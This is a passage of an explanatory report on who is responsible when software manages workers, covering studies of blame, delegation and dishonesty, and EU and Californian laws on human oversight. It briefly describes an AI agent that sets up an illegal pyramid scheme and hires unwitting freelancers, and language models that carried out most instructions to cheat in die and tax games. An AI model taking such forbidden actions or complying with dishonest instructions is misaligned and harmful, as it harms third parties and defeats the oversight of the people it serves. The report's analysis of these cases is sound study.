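Suppose Ana misses aisle 9 in the morning's plan, and one of her pickers trips over the electrician's cable in the dark and breaks his wrist. "Who is responsible?" could mean four things: who caused the accident, who had the authority to prevent it, who has to explain it, and who bears the consequences. The software, the electrician and Ana all helped to cause it. Ana had the authority to prevent it because she accepted the plan, and she will have to explain that decision to her manager. The picker bears the most serious consequence, his injury, though the company may pay compensation and Ana may get a reprimand.

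Now suppose Ben ducks under the tape because of the countdown and trips over the same cable. He is one of the causes because he walked in, but other people had the authority to close the aisle in the system or give him more time. Whoever chose 55 seconds may never hear about the accident, while Ben still has to explain why he ignored the tape. He also hurts his wrist, and his rate probably falls.

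### Explaining a decision you didn't make

Interviews by Lee and colleagues show how these parts of responsibility are separated in ordinary jobs. The researchers spoke with six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work a system scheduled or steered, for about 90 minutes each at their workplaces, where the workers also demonstrated the software. They then compared who issued each important decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered if it went wrong.

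For the doctors, the software was an *assistant*. It suggested diagnoses or flagged something odd on a scan, and the doctor made the decision and was responsible for the result. "We make the final call," one radiologist said. He wanted the software to warn him when it was likely to be unreliable, for example when a scan's slices were too thick for it to spot a bleed. He also thought experts and trainees needed different explanations, but the software gave everyone the same explanation.

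At the banks, the software was an *arbiter*. It approved or refused loans, and an employee told the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could say was that he was sorry. Two branch managers had seen applicants whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but the system gave them little room to record that or change the recommendation.

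In the third group, the software was a *manager*, and workers had to justify any departure from its output. This gives people a reason to follow bad advice. A recruiter who hires the wrong person on the system's recommendation will face less criticism than one who hires the wrong person against its advice.

Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers must answer for outcomes that a system largely determined. It was clearest at the banks, while the doctors mostly avoided it because they could overrule the software as part of their normal job.

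| What goes wrong | Who or what causes it | Who has authority | Who explains it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor accepts a wrong suggestion | The software and the doctor | The doctor | The doctor | The patient, and perhaps the doctor or hospital |
| A bank's software refuses a reliable customer | The software and the people who set its rules | The bank | The employee at the desk | The customer, and the bank in lost business |
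| Ben follows his scanner into a dark aisle | The software, Ben and whoever left the aisle open in the system | Supervisors and engineers | Ben | Ben, and perhaps the company |

"Accountability" here covers both having to explain a decision and losing money over it. The bankers whom Lee and colleagues quote describe awkward conversations but no lost wages, whereas Ben can lose wages. Saying that authority has shifted to the AI is also a little misleading, because somebody at the bank chose the software and could replace it. Authority has moved from the bankers who use the software to other people at the bank, perhaps at head office.

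Sixteen interviews can show that this happens but not how often. All the workers were in the United States, and the researchers didn't interview the executives who bought the systems or the customers. Each role also came almost entirely from one kind of work, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so the bankers' frustration may come from the software or from working in a business that has to refuse people. Bank clerks had to explain head office's refusals long before this software existed, though they could sometimes telephone whoever had made the decision.

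### The operators at Three Mile Island

Having to explain an accident can easily turn into taking the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

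One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

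Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times reported on its front page that human error was mainly to blame. A presidential commission described systemic problems but still wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she argues that "human error" meant their errors, not those of the people who designed the control room or the managers who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

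Not every accident ends this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong. If she is right, an overseer who notices a problem but can't fix it is more likely to be blamed than one who notices nothing. Ben would then be at greater risk of blame because he can see the tape.

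Elish picked her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common crumple zones are.

### Hired to say yes

An organisation can also create such a position before anything goes wrong. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term *quasi-automation* for a system that is fully automated in practice but includes a person as a rubber stamp. In one example, an algorithm combines air passengers' booking records with social media data to estimate who might be a criminal, and suggests whom police officers should search at the border. Wagner argues that although an officer can ignore these suggestions in theory, in practice she has to search everyone the algorithm picks, partly because the police use the results to find out whether it works. She is personally liable if a search was unjustified, but when Wagner wrote, no legal framework made the software's developers liable for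 its errors.

His claim that officers follow every suggestion is based partly on conversations with people who know the field, so it serves better as an illustration than as a finding about border police.

Wagner offers seven signs for telling whether a human reviewer makes real decisions or just rubber-stamps the system's. Four are the reviewer's time, training, information and authority. Two more are how much support she gets with stressful work, and whether she has to adapt to the system or the system to her. The seventh is her legal liability. If a company gives a reviewer little time and no training but a great deal of liability, she may be there mainly to take the blame.

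He adds that a reviewer with real authority should disagree with the machine regularly, but the number of overrides is a weak measure of review quality, especially when the system is very accurate.

Wagner thinks the law encourages quasi-automation by assuming that either a human or a machine must be at fault. Companies can avoid rules for fully automated decisions by adding a person. He would rather treat the two as a combined system. He points to European aviation rules, which aim to help investigators fix the cause of a mistake by protecting front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes, though not for gross negligence.

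### Whom do people blame?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested whether people blame an AI system whenever it performs the last step, as they would if blame simply fell on whoever is nearest to the harm. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a short story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts on behalf of a user, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The AI did the hacking in every version, and only the user's part changed.

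| What the user told the AI | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Nothing of the kind; the AI chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame went to whoever chose the illegal method, even when they were further from the crime. But the user still got nearly 50 points of blame in the last version, where the AI made every decision.

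Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, which is much closer to Ben's position. Participants consistently judged the human to be the greater cause. An order from a machine therefore doesn't relieve a human of blame in the way that an order from a human relieves a machine of most of it. It's reasonable to hold someone responsible for robbing a bank even if a computer suggested it. But the human in the story faced no countdown and had no wages at stake, and a person who walks into a dark aisle to keep his job has a better excuse.

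Mentioning the developer also made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. This supports Elish's concern about newspapers, because readers can hardly consider a designer whom the article leaves out. Participants in these experiments also knew exactly what everyone had done, unlike newspaper readers in 1979 or a manager with only a scan log.

People sometimes blame the machine more than the human, as they did in two studies of self-driving vehicles that Carro and Lagnado cite. The source of bad advice, human or machine, also seems to make little difference to how people judge someone who follows it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice. They shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (37.8) than to an AI one (35.7), but punished the person no less when the adviser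 was human.

### Telling a machine what you want

The discussion so far has mostly left out the person giving the orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied that person directly. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways.

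| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if it is 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study had 801 participants, and those in the three program groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they behaved almost identically.

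The last figure is a bit less shocking than it looks. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. If the positions were evenly spaced, the mildest form of cheating was worth about four cents in total. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the dial alone can't explain them.

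Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. Someone who writes "if it is 2, report 6" has to admit to herself that she is lying. She can avoid that admission if she only has to set a dial to favor profit and the machine works out how to lie.

They also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for a human and those meant for an AI. In the die game and a similar game about paying tax, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave. The dial result should stay relevant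 longer because it measures how people behave.

Nobody got hurt in the die game, so it doesn't prove that managers would harm workers in the same way, but they might. An operations manager who would never write "send pickers into unlit aisles" can set the system to maximise items per hour, which could have the same effect. If she later blames the algorithm, she is doing what Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call *agency laundering*, which means using a technology to obscure one's responsibility and avoid accounting for the result.

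People can also act selfishly by delegating to other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to choose a human to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least. But in the paper's own experiment, delegating to artificial agents made people behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The kind of task and the form of the instruction seem to matter more than delegation itself.

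### The case for machines that keep records

Suppose Ben works for a human supervisor who dislikes him and gives him the heavy aisles every morning. The supervisor writes nothing down, and if anyone asks, he says somebody had to do it. Ben may be right that the supervisor's dislike is the reason, but never be able to prove it.

Software that assigned the aisles would leave a record of every assignment. An investigator could count how often Ben got the heavy ones and compare him with the other pickers. She could also rerun the same morning, changing only Ben's identity. If he then got lighter aisles, she would have better evidence of unfairness than anyone could get by questioning the supervisor. The blog post *The Future of Human Agency* argues that automated systems can in theory be "instrumented, rerun, traced, verified, audited" in far more detail than human ones. Köbis and colleagues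 add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could discourage some people from cheating.

Software also applies the same rule to everyone. As long as the law holds employers liable for what their tools do, an injured worker doesn't have to find out which engineer made the mistake.

All of this is a good reason to keep logs. They work fairly well in Ana's arrangement, because she can look up both the plan she received and the one she accepted. Whether they work for Ben depends on who holds them and who may read them.

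The employer or its software supplier usually holds the records, and Ben sees only one item at a time. Masters and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in their model of an AI manager. The manager can inspect tasks and read the chat history, while a worker may see only his own tasks, messages and output. With that view, Ben couldn't check whether he gets the heavy aisles more often than his colleagues. Lucy M., the suspended courier in Texas, had to clear herself with her own records. Even the Senate committee's staff got few of Amazon's documents.

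Reading the log might not help Ben anyway. It would show an auditor his false "missing" report but not the tape. The meeting where managers settled on 55 seconds, the decision that led to his report, may have left no record at all.

Rerunning a decision is possible only if somebody kept the data and the version of the software used to make it, and privacy law can limit how long a company keeps data about its workers. Even then, a language-model agent may give a different answer the second time. Andon Labs could reconstruct how its agent came to recommend a dismissal because the lab was reading everything, which few employers will do.

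### When an agent hires a person

Responsibility is split further when a user instructs an AI agent and the agent hires a stranger. Krook (2026) examines such chains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, mainly under British criminal law. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and pays people on a freelance site to register the company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is horrified.

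Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty mind. The user didn't intend a crime, and the developer didn't foresee one. The agent isn't a legal person, so no court can convict it. The people it hired are guilty only if they knew, or perhaps if they deliberately avoided finding out. If they did neither, nobody can be convicted of the crime. This is a *responsibility gap*, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose makers can't predict their behaviour.

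The law has dealt with unwitting helpers for centuries. Krook describes an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder because he had planned the crime, but not the wife, who was an *innocent agent* because she didn't know about the poison. In the pyramid scheme, the same reasoning places responsibility on the AI agent but not on the user above it, who planned nothing.

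Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each, which makes 20 possible findings of guilt. He counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten that depend on things such as knowledge or negligence, and nine in which the party isn't liable. The count of nine overstates the gap in responsibility. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario, and one party's innocence leaves a gap only if nobody else in the scenario is guilty. That happens in cases such as the pyramid scheme, where every human can honestly say they didn't know.

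The gap is also mainly in criminal law. Somebody who lost money in the scheme might still sue the user or the developer for negligence, which doesn't require intent. So a court might be able to award damages even when it can't convict anyone.

Krook rejects punishing agents, since a user could start again in a new chat. He proposes making users and hired workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, whether or not they intended harm, and making developers liable for harm to the public. This seems reasonable for users. A person who gives an agent a payment card and a vague goal may not foresee a pyramid scheme, but she can foresee that something might go wrong, and she stands to profit.

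Stricter liability is harder to defend when it applies to the person hired. He may have been paid $20 to deliver an envelope without knowing what the other workers were doing. Krook himself notes that when the user is anonymous, the hired worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives them a strong incentive to find a way to hold him responsible. Stricter liability would make that easier, even though he knew less about the scheme than anyone else in the chain.

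## What does the law require of the human?

Krook's scenarios concern blame after harm has happened. Other laws try to prevent harm by requiring a person to make the decision, review it when a worker objects, be able to step in while the system is running, or keep checking how the system affects people over time.

These duties guard against different errors. A rule that only a human may dismiss Ben could save his job, but it wouldn't stop his scanner from sending him into aisle 9.

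| Law | What a person must do | Who is covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Make significant decisions, or review automated ones on request where the law allows them | People in the EU | May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Decide on suspensions and dismissals, review decisions, monitor the system's effects | People who work through platforms in the EU | December 2026, in states that have written it into national law |
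| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | People affected by high-risk AI, including much of the AI that manages workers | December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Corroborate an automated basis for discipline or dismissal | Workers in California | July 2027 |
| Warehouse quota laws | Nothing in particular; they restrict the quota itself | Workers at large warehouses in some US states | January 2022 in California, later elsewhere |

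### Decisions that software may not make alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

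Losing a job clearly counts as significant. It is harder to say when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. If clicking "approve" were enough, companies could easily escape Article 22 through what Wagner calls quasi-automation. As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, European privacy regulators' guidelines therefore require that human involvement be more than a symbolic gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

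On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled out another way of avoiding the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA refused to give details and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision.

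The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's reading of the law, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA didn't have to explain it.

The same reasoning could apply to scores used at work. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing 200 pickers in a year, and managers agree 198 times. The managers formally made all 200 decisions, but after SCHUFA, a court might find that the software had effectively made them when it scored the pickers. The court would still need to know why the managers agreed, since they might have looked into each case and found the recommendation sound. It would also have to decide whether the ruling applies when one employer both produces the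 score and acts on it, because SCHUFA involved two separate companies.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

In three linked rulings of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what human reviewers had done. One ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. It said its internal protocols required them to consider facts besides those from the software.

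De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* adds that both employees had to agree. In 2021 the district court accepted this requirement, which sounds careful in theory, as meaningful human involvement.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the two employees made a difference. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber hadn't shown its Kraków team's checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding. It held that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by solely automated means, in breach of Article 22.

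Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible. It makes sense to look for an interview, because a driver can explain something the record leaves out, such as why a trip took an odd route. But a company could easily stage interviews by phoning every driver for five minutes and never changing a decision.

Uber lost because it couldn't show how the Kraków employees' judgement had influenced the outcome, though the ruling doesn't establish that they ignored their files. If Amazon had to show the same thing, its assurance about its Flex drivers that "There is always a human involved" would probably not be enough either.

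In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions in which it found no human reviewer. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how, between 2018 and 2022, software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

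According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), Uber replied that the suspensions were brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It has appealed against the fine. The regulator has confirmed that the violations have stopped, but the appeal could still settle how long a suspension must last before it counts as significant. A week's suspension was significant for Lucy M., the courier who fell behind on her rent.

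### The same rule for platforms, in four countries

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22. Its Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The article makes no exception for contracts or consent. Most of the directive's rules on software also protect people who are genuinely self-employed, so a courier doesn't first have to prove she is an employee.

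This makes emergencies harder to handle. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that his driver is drunk, the platform can't let software suspend her and have someone look at the case on Monday. It needs a person on duty with the authority to decide. Uber can easily afford that, but a taxi app with 80 drivers in one town might find it harder.

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law before workers can generally rely on it against a company. Only four of the 27 member states had done so by the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met some of the requirements.

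*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft a day before the deadline. The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Until the other 23 states act, their platform workers depend mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

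### California's second attempt

California has adopted a narrower rule after an earlier bill, SB 7, failed. The legislature passed SB 7 in 2025, and it would have regulated employers' use of automated decision systems in hiring, discipline, promotion and dismissal. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Labor Code to regulate automated decision systems in employment* explains that employers would have had to give written notice before deploying such a system, keep an updated list of the systems they used, and tell job applicants about them.

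Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He agreed that these systems can harm workers, but objected that the bill required notices from any business using even the most harmless tool and did little about actual misuse. He also thought some of its restrictions were too broad and wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked.

Its successor, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, concentrates on discipline and dismissal. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's summary, describes the two main rules, which take effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it *primarily*, a human must corroborate the basis for the decision, and the employer must notify the worker.

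Suppose software flags a warehouse picker for 40 idle minutes. SB 947 forbids the manager from issuing a warning if the flag is her only reason. If the flag is her main reason, somebody has to corroborate it. Checking the conveyor's maintenance log could help a great deal, but checking the picker's hourly rate could help very little, because the same 40 minutes would have lowered the rate too.

The penalties are modest. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers, lists a civil penalty of $500 for a violation and remedies such as reinstatement. At $500 per violation, an employer would have to commit more than 1.9 million violations to owe as much as the Dutch regulator fined Uber. The state's Labor Commissioner enforces the law, and workers can't bring their own lawsuits under it. If corroborating a case takes an hour of a manager's time, worth $60, a cynical employer facing only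 the $500 penalty would save money by skipping it unless it expected to be caught more than 12% of the time. Having to take a dismissed worker back is a stronger deterrent.

### Asking a person to look again

When the GDPR lets a company automate a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can still ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the outcome. Italy's privacy regulator has twice found that Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, failed to provide these safeguards.

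Foodinho's software scored couriers partly on their record of taking shifts and orders and on feedback from customers and restaurants. Couriers with higher scores could book shifts earlier, so a bad score limited a courier's choice of work even if nobody suspended the account. In 2021 the regulator fined the company €2.6 million. It also ordered Foodinho to check that the system's data and results were accurate, and to give couriers a way to reach a person and contest such decisions.

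The regulator investigated Foodinho again after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier, died in a road collision in Florence in October 2022. After his death, the company sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for not complying with its terms. In November 2024 the regulator fined Foodinho €5 million in a case covering more than 35,000 couriers, and found that the company still hadn't properly provided for human intervention.

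Cost is a poor excuse for this. If 1% of those 35,000 couriers contested a decision each week and each review took 20 minutes, the 350 reviews would take about 117 hours, which is roughly a week's full-time work for three people.

The Platform Work Directive is more specific about what such a review involves. Workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and the platform must give them a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform suspends an account or withholds pay, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for review. If a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay adequate compensation.

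The word "supports" fixes a problem in the GDPR. Metikoš explains that the Amsterdam court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, although Austria's regulator had read it more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a platform that adds a competent reviewer complies with Article 22, but this right no longer entitles the driver to an explanation of the software, even if the software did most of the work in reaching the decision.

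For decisions that do qualify, the court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose the factors involved and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The drivers had asked how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud, and the court granted most of these requests. It didn't accept trade secrecy as grounds for withholding everything.

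The drivers won the case but didn't immediately get the information. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

A right to review also depends on workers using it. Sandra C., the grocery shopper in Texas, took an online course she didn't need because it seemed easier than appealing. If she lived in Italy, the platform would have to answer a request for review within two weeks, but she might still choose the course.

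### Being able to stop the system

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to intervene before anyone complains. Under Article 14, companies that build *high-risk* systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, though experiments suggest that people who know an AI can be wrong still miss many of its mistakes.

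Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the systems work, and to keep their logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

Annex III of the Act lists the workplace uses of AI that count as high-risk. They include recruiting people, deciding on promotion, dismissal or other terms of work, monitoring and evaluating performance, and allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits. Software that sends Ben to aisle 9 because he has been the fastest picker this month is probably on the list, but choosing him because he is the nearest picker probably wouldn't be enough to put it there.

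The software must also meet the Act's definition of AI. A program that only follows rules written by people generally doesn't, so the Act may not cover a scanner that calculates items per hour and sends a warning when the rate falls below a fixed number. This is a serious gap, because a worker can lose their job because of a simple rule as easily as because of a sophisticated model. Article 22 of the GDPR covers simple software too.

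These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

When they do apply, Ben will probably not be the overseer. His employer can give the job to an analyst at head office who has completed the training and can switch the system off, but has never seen the tape across the aisle. The Act requires the employer to monitor the system, and a good employer would ask the pickers what goes wrong. But Articles 14 and 26 don't give pickers a way to stop the system. They also don't specify how many decisions one person may oversee.

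### Checking what happens over time

Some harms can't be found by reviewing decisions one at a time. Simet and Bacciarelli, who write for Human Rights Watch's campaign on platform work, cite a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo. Its system reduced couriers' access to shifts when they missed work, and it treated a missed shift the same way whether the courier was ill, on strike or hadn't turned up. Because the discrimination was in the rule itself, a reviewer comparing any single score with the rule would have found the score correct.

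The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate, with workers' representatives and at least every two years, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If platforms find that these decisions carry a high risk of discrimination or have infringed workers' rights, they must, where necessary, change the system or stop using it.

Article 10 also requires enough staff for this work, with the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. The AI Act's oversight articles contain no such protection. It matters a great deal in practice, because a reviewer can't keep reinstating couriers if her manager replaces her for it.

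The law lets a platform wait two years between evaluations of its system. If the platform shortens delivery times a month after one evaluation, couriers could work at the new pace for 23 months before the next. A separate article forbids platforms from using these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, but it protects only employees.

None of this covers warehouses like Ben's. The European Commission plans to propose a broader Quality Jobs Act at the end of 2026. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* lists algorithmic management and AI at work among five priorities in the second consultation, which ran until 28 September. At that stage the Commission had not yet decided whether to propose one directive or several. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, and judging by the slow progress of the platform rules, Ben probably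 won't see much change before the 2030s.

### Limiting the pace itself

Several US states regulate warehouse quotas directly instead of relying on an overseer. California's law took effect in January 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar ones. In California, employers with large warehouses must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her and what may happen if she misses it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules.

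Carla's target is 300 items an hour, so a six-minute trip to the toilet puts her 30 items behind. The employer can't lawfully punish her for missing those 30, so it has to lower her target for that hour or excuse the shortfall. The law covers reasonable walking time as well as the visit itself. Under such a law, the manager in Washington state who excused 14 minutes of walking but issued a warning for the other 34 would have trouble defending the warning if the worker was telling the truth about where he had been.

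These laws limit the pace of work only indirectly. They don't set a maximum number of items per hour, and a target of 450 may be legal if a worker can meet it without giving up her breaks or breaking a safety rule. Amazon tried and abandoned a much more direct limit, Project Elderwand's cap of 1,940 items a shift.

The laws make hidden targets riskier for employers. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, because it hadn't given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers against their colleagues. The Commissioner considered this exactly the sort of system the law was meant to address. Amazon appealed the fine.

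California workers who think a quota has broken the law can also ask for their own speed data from the past 90 days. In Minnesota, the state must decide whether to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above its industry's average, even if no worker asks it to.

### Is a required human worth having?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules like Article 22 can make things worse. He reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies make a flawed system look safe. A government can justify adopting software it would otherwise struggle to defend by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when the software goes wrong.

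Green would put the burden on the institution before it starts using the system. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that case and reject it.

Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies quite well to employers. The Uber rulings are partly a counterexample. Uber pointed to its human reviewers in Kraków, and the district court accepted them, but the appeal court didn't. The legal requirement for a human gave three drivers a way to win. But they had to go to court, and until the appeal succeeded, the reviewers gave the system the legitimacy that Green worries about. His objection is weaker against the parts of the Platform Work Directive that require staffing, authority and regular evaluation, and it hardly applies to quota laws, which don't depend on human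 reviewers.

Employers complain of burdens without benefit, and Newsom partly agreed when he vetoed SB 7. Under the bill, a café with 12 staff that used software to draft its weekly rota would probably have had to send notices and keep a list, without anyone learning whether the rota was fair. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell warn companies about stricter requirements in Europe and uncertainty over how each country will implement them.

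The complaint is less persuasive for dismissals. Even at three hours each, properly reviewing 100 proposed dismissals a year would take one person less than two months, and the company would avoid losing some good workers by mistake.

Unions regard rules of this kind as a necessary minimum. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's source. In Europe, *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*, from the European unions' confederation, ETUC, calls for directives that would regulate AI at work on a "human-in-control" principle. A courier whom the platform can replace within minutes lacks the leverage to negotiate her own right of appeal. Strong unions can bargain for more. SB 947 exempts some workers whose union contracts expressly waive the law and include certain protections of their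 own.

A minimum can also lower standards. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws as they implement the directive.

### The person who only uses a tool

Nearly all of these rules protect people that a system makes decisions about, so they do little for Ana. Her planning software produces a picking plan that she can accept or reject. The software makes no decisions about her, so Article 22 doesn't apply. It probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act either, unless it assigns work based on her pickers' behaviour or traits. No law discussed here gives her ten minutes to check the plan or protects her if she rejects it and the lorries leave late.

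Older law still applies. An employer has to keep its warehouse safe regardless of who or what plans the work, and a picker hurt by a falling paint tin may be able to claim compensation. An accountant who sends a client false figures can't excuse herself by blaming a chatbot. These rules give employers and professionals a reason to check an AI's work, but don't specify how.

If Ana used AI to rank her pickers for dismissal, she would still be directing the system, but it would now be high-risk because of what it could do to other people. From December 2027, her employer would have to make sure that whoever oversees it, probably Ana herself, has the training, authority and support to do so.

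Doctorow's radiologist formally has more legal protection than Ana. AI that reads medical scans generally counts as high-risk through separate EU rules on medical devices, so its makers will have to design it for human oversight, and the hospital will have to make sure she has the competence and authority to overrule it. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many scans the hospital may ask her to sign in an hour.

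## What makes oversight work better in either arrangement?

Ana already has the authority to reject a plan, so most remedies for her would help her notice what is wrong with it. Ben already notices many problems, so he would benefit mostly from changes to what happens after he notices one.

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies for people who oversee AI agents. Their paper argues a position and includes no trial of its own, so the support comes from other research, much of it on simpler systems. These are the proposals that matter most for someone like Ana:

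| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own answer before seeing the AI's | Anchoring | Tested in short experiments |
| Send people only the cases that need judgement | Approval fatigue | Tested with fact-checkers |
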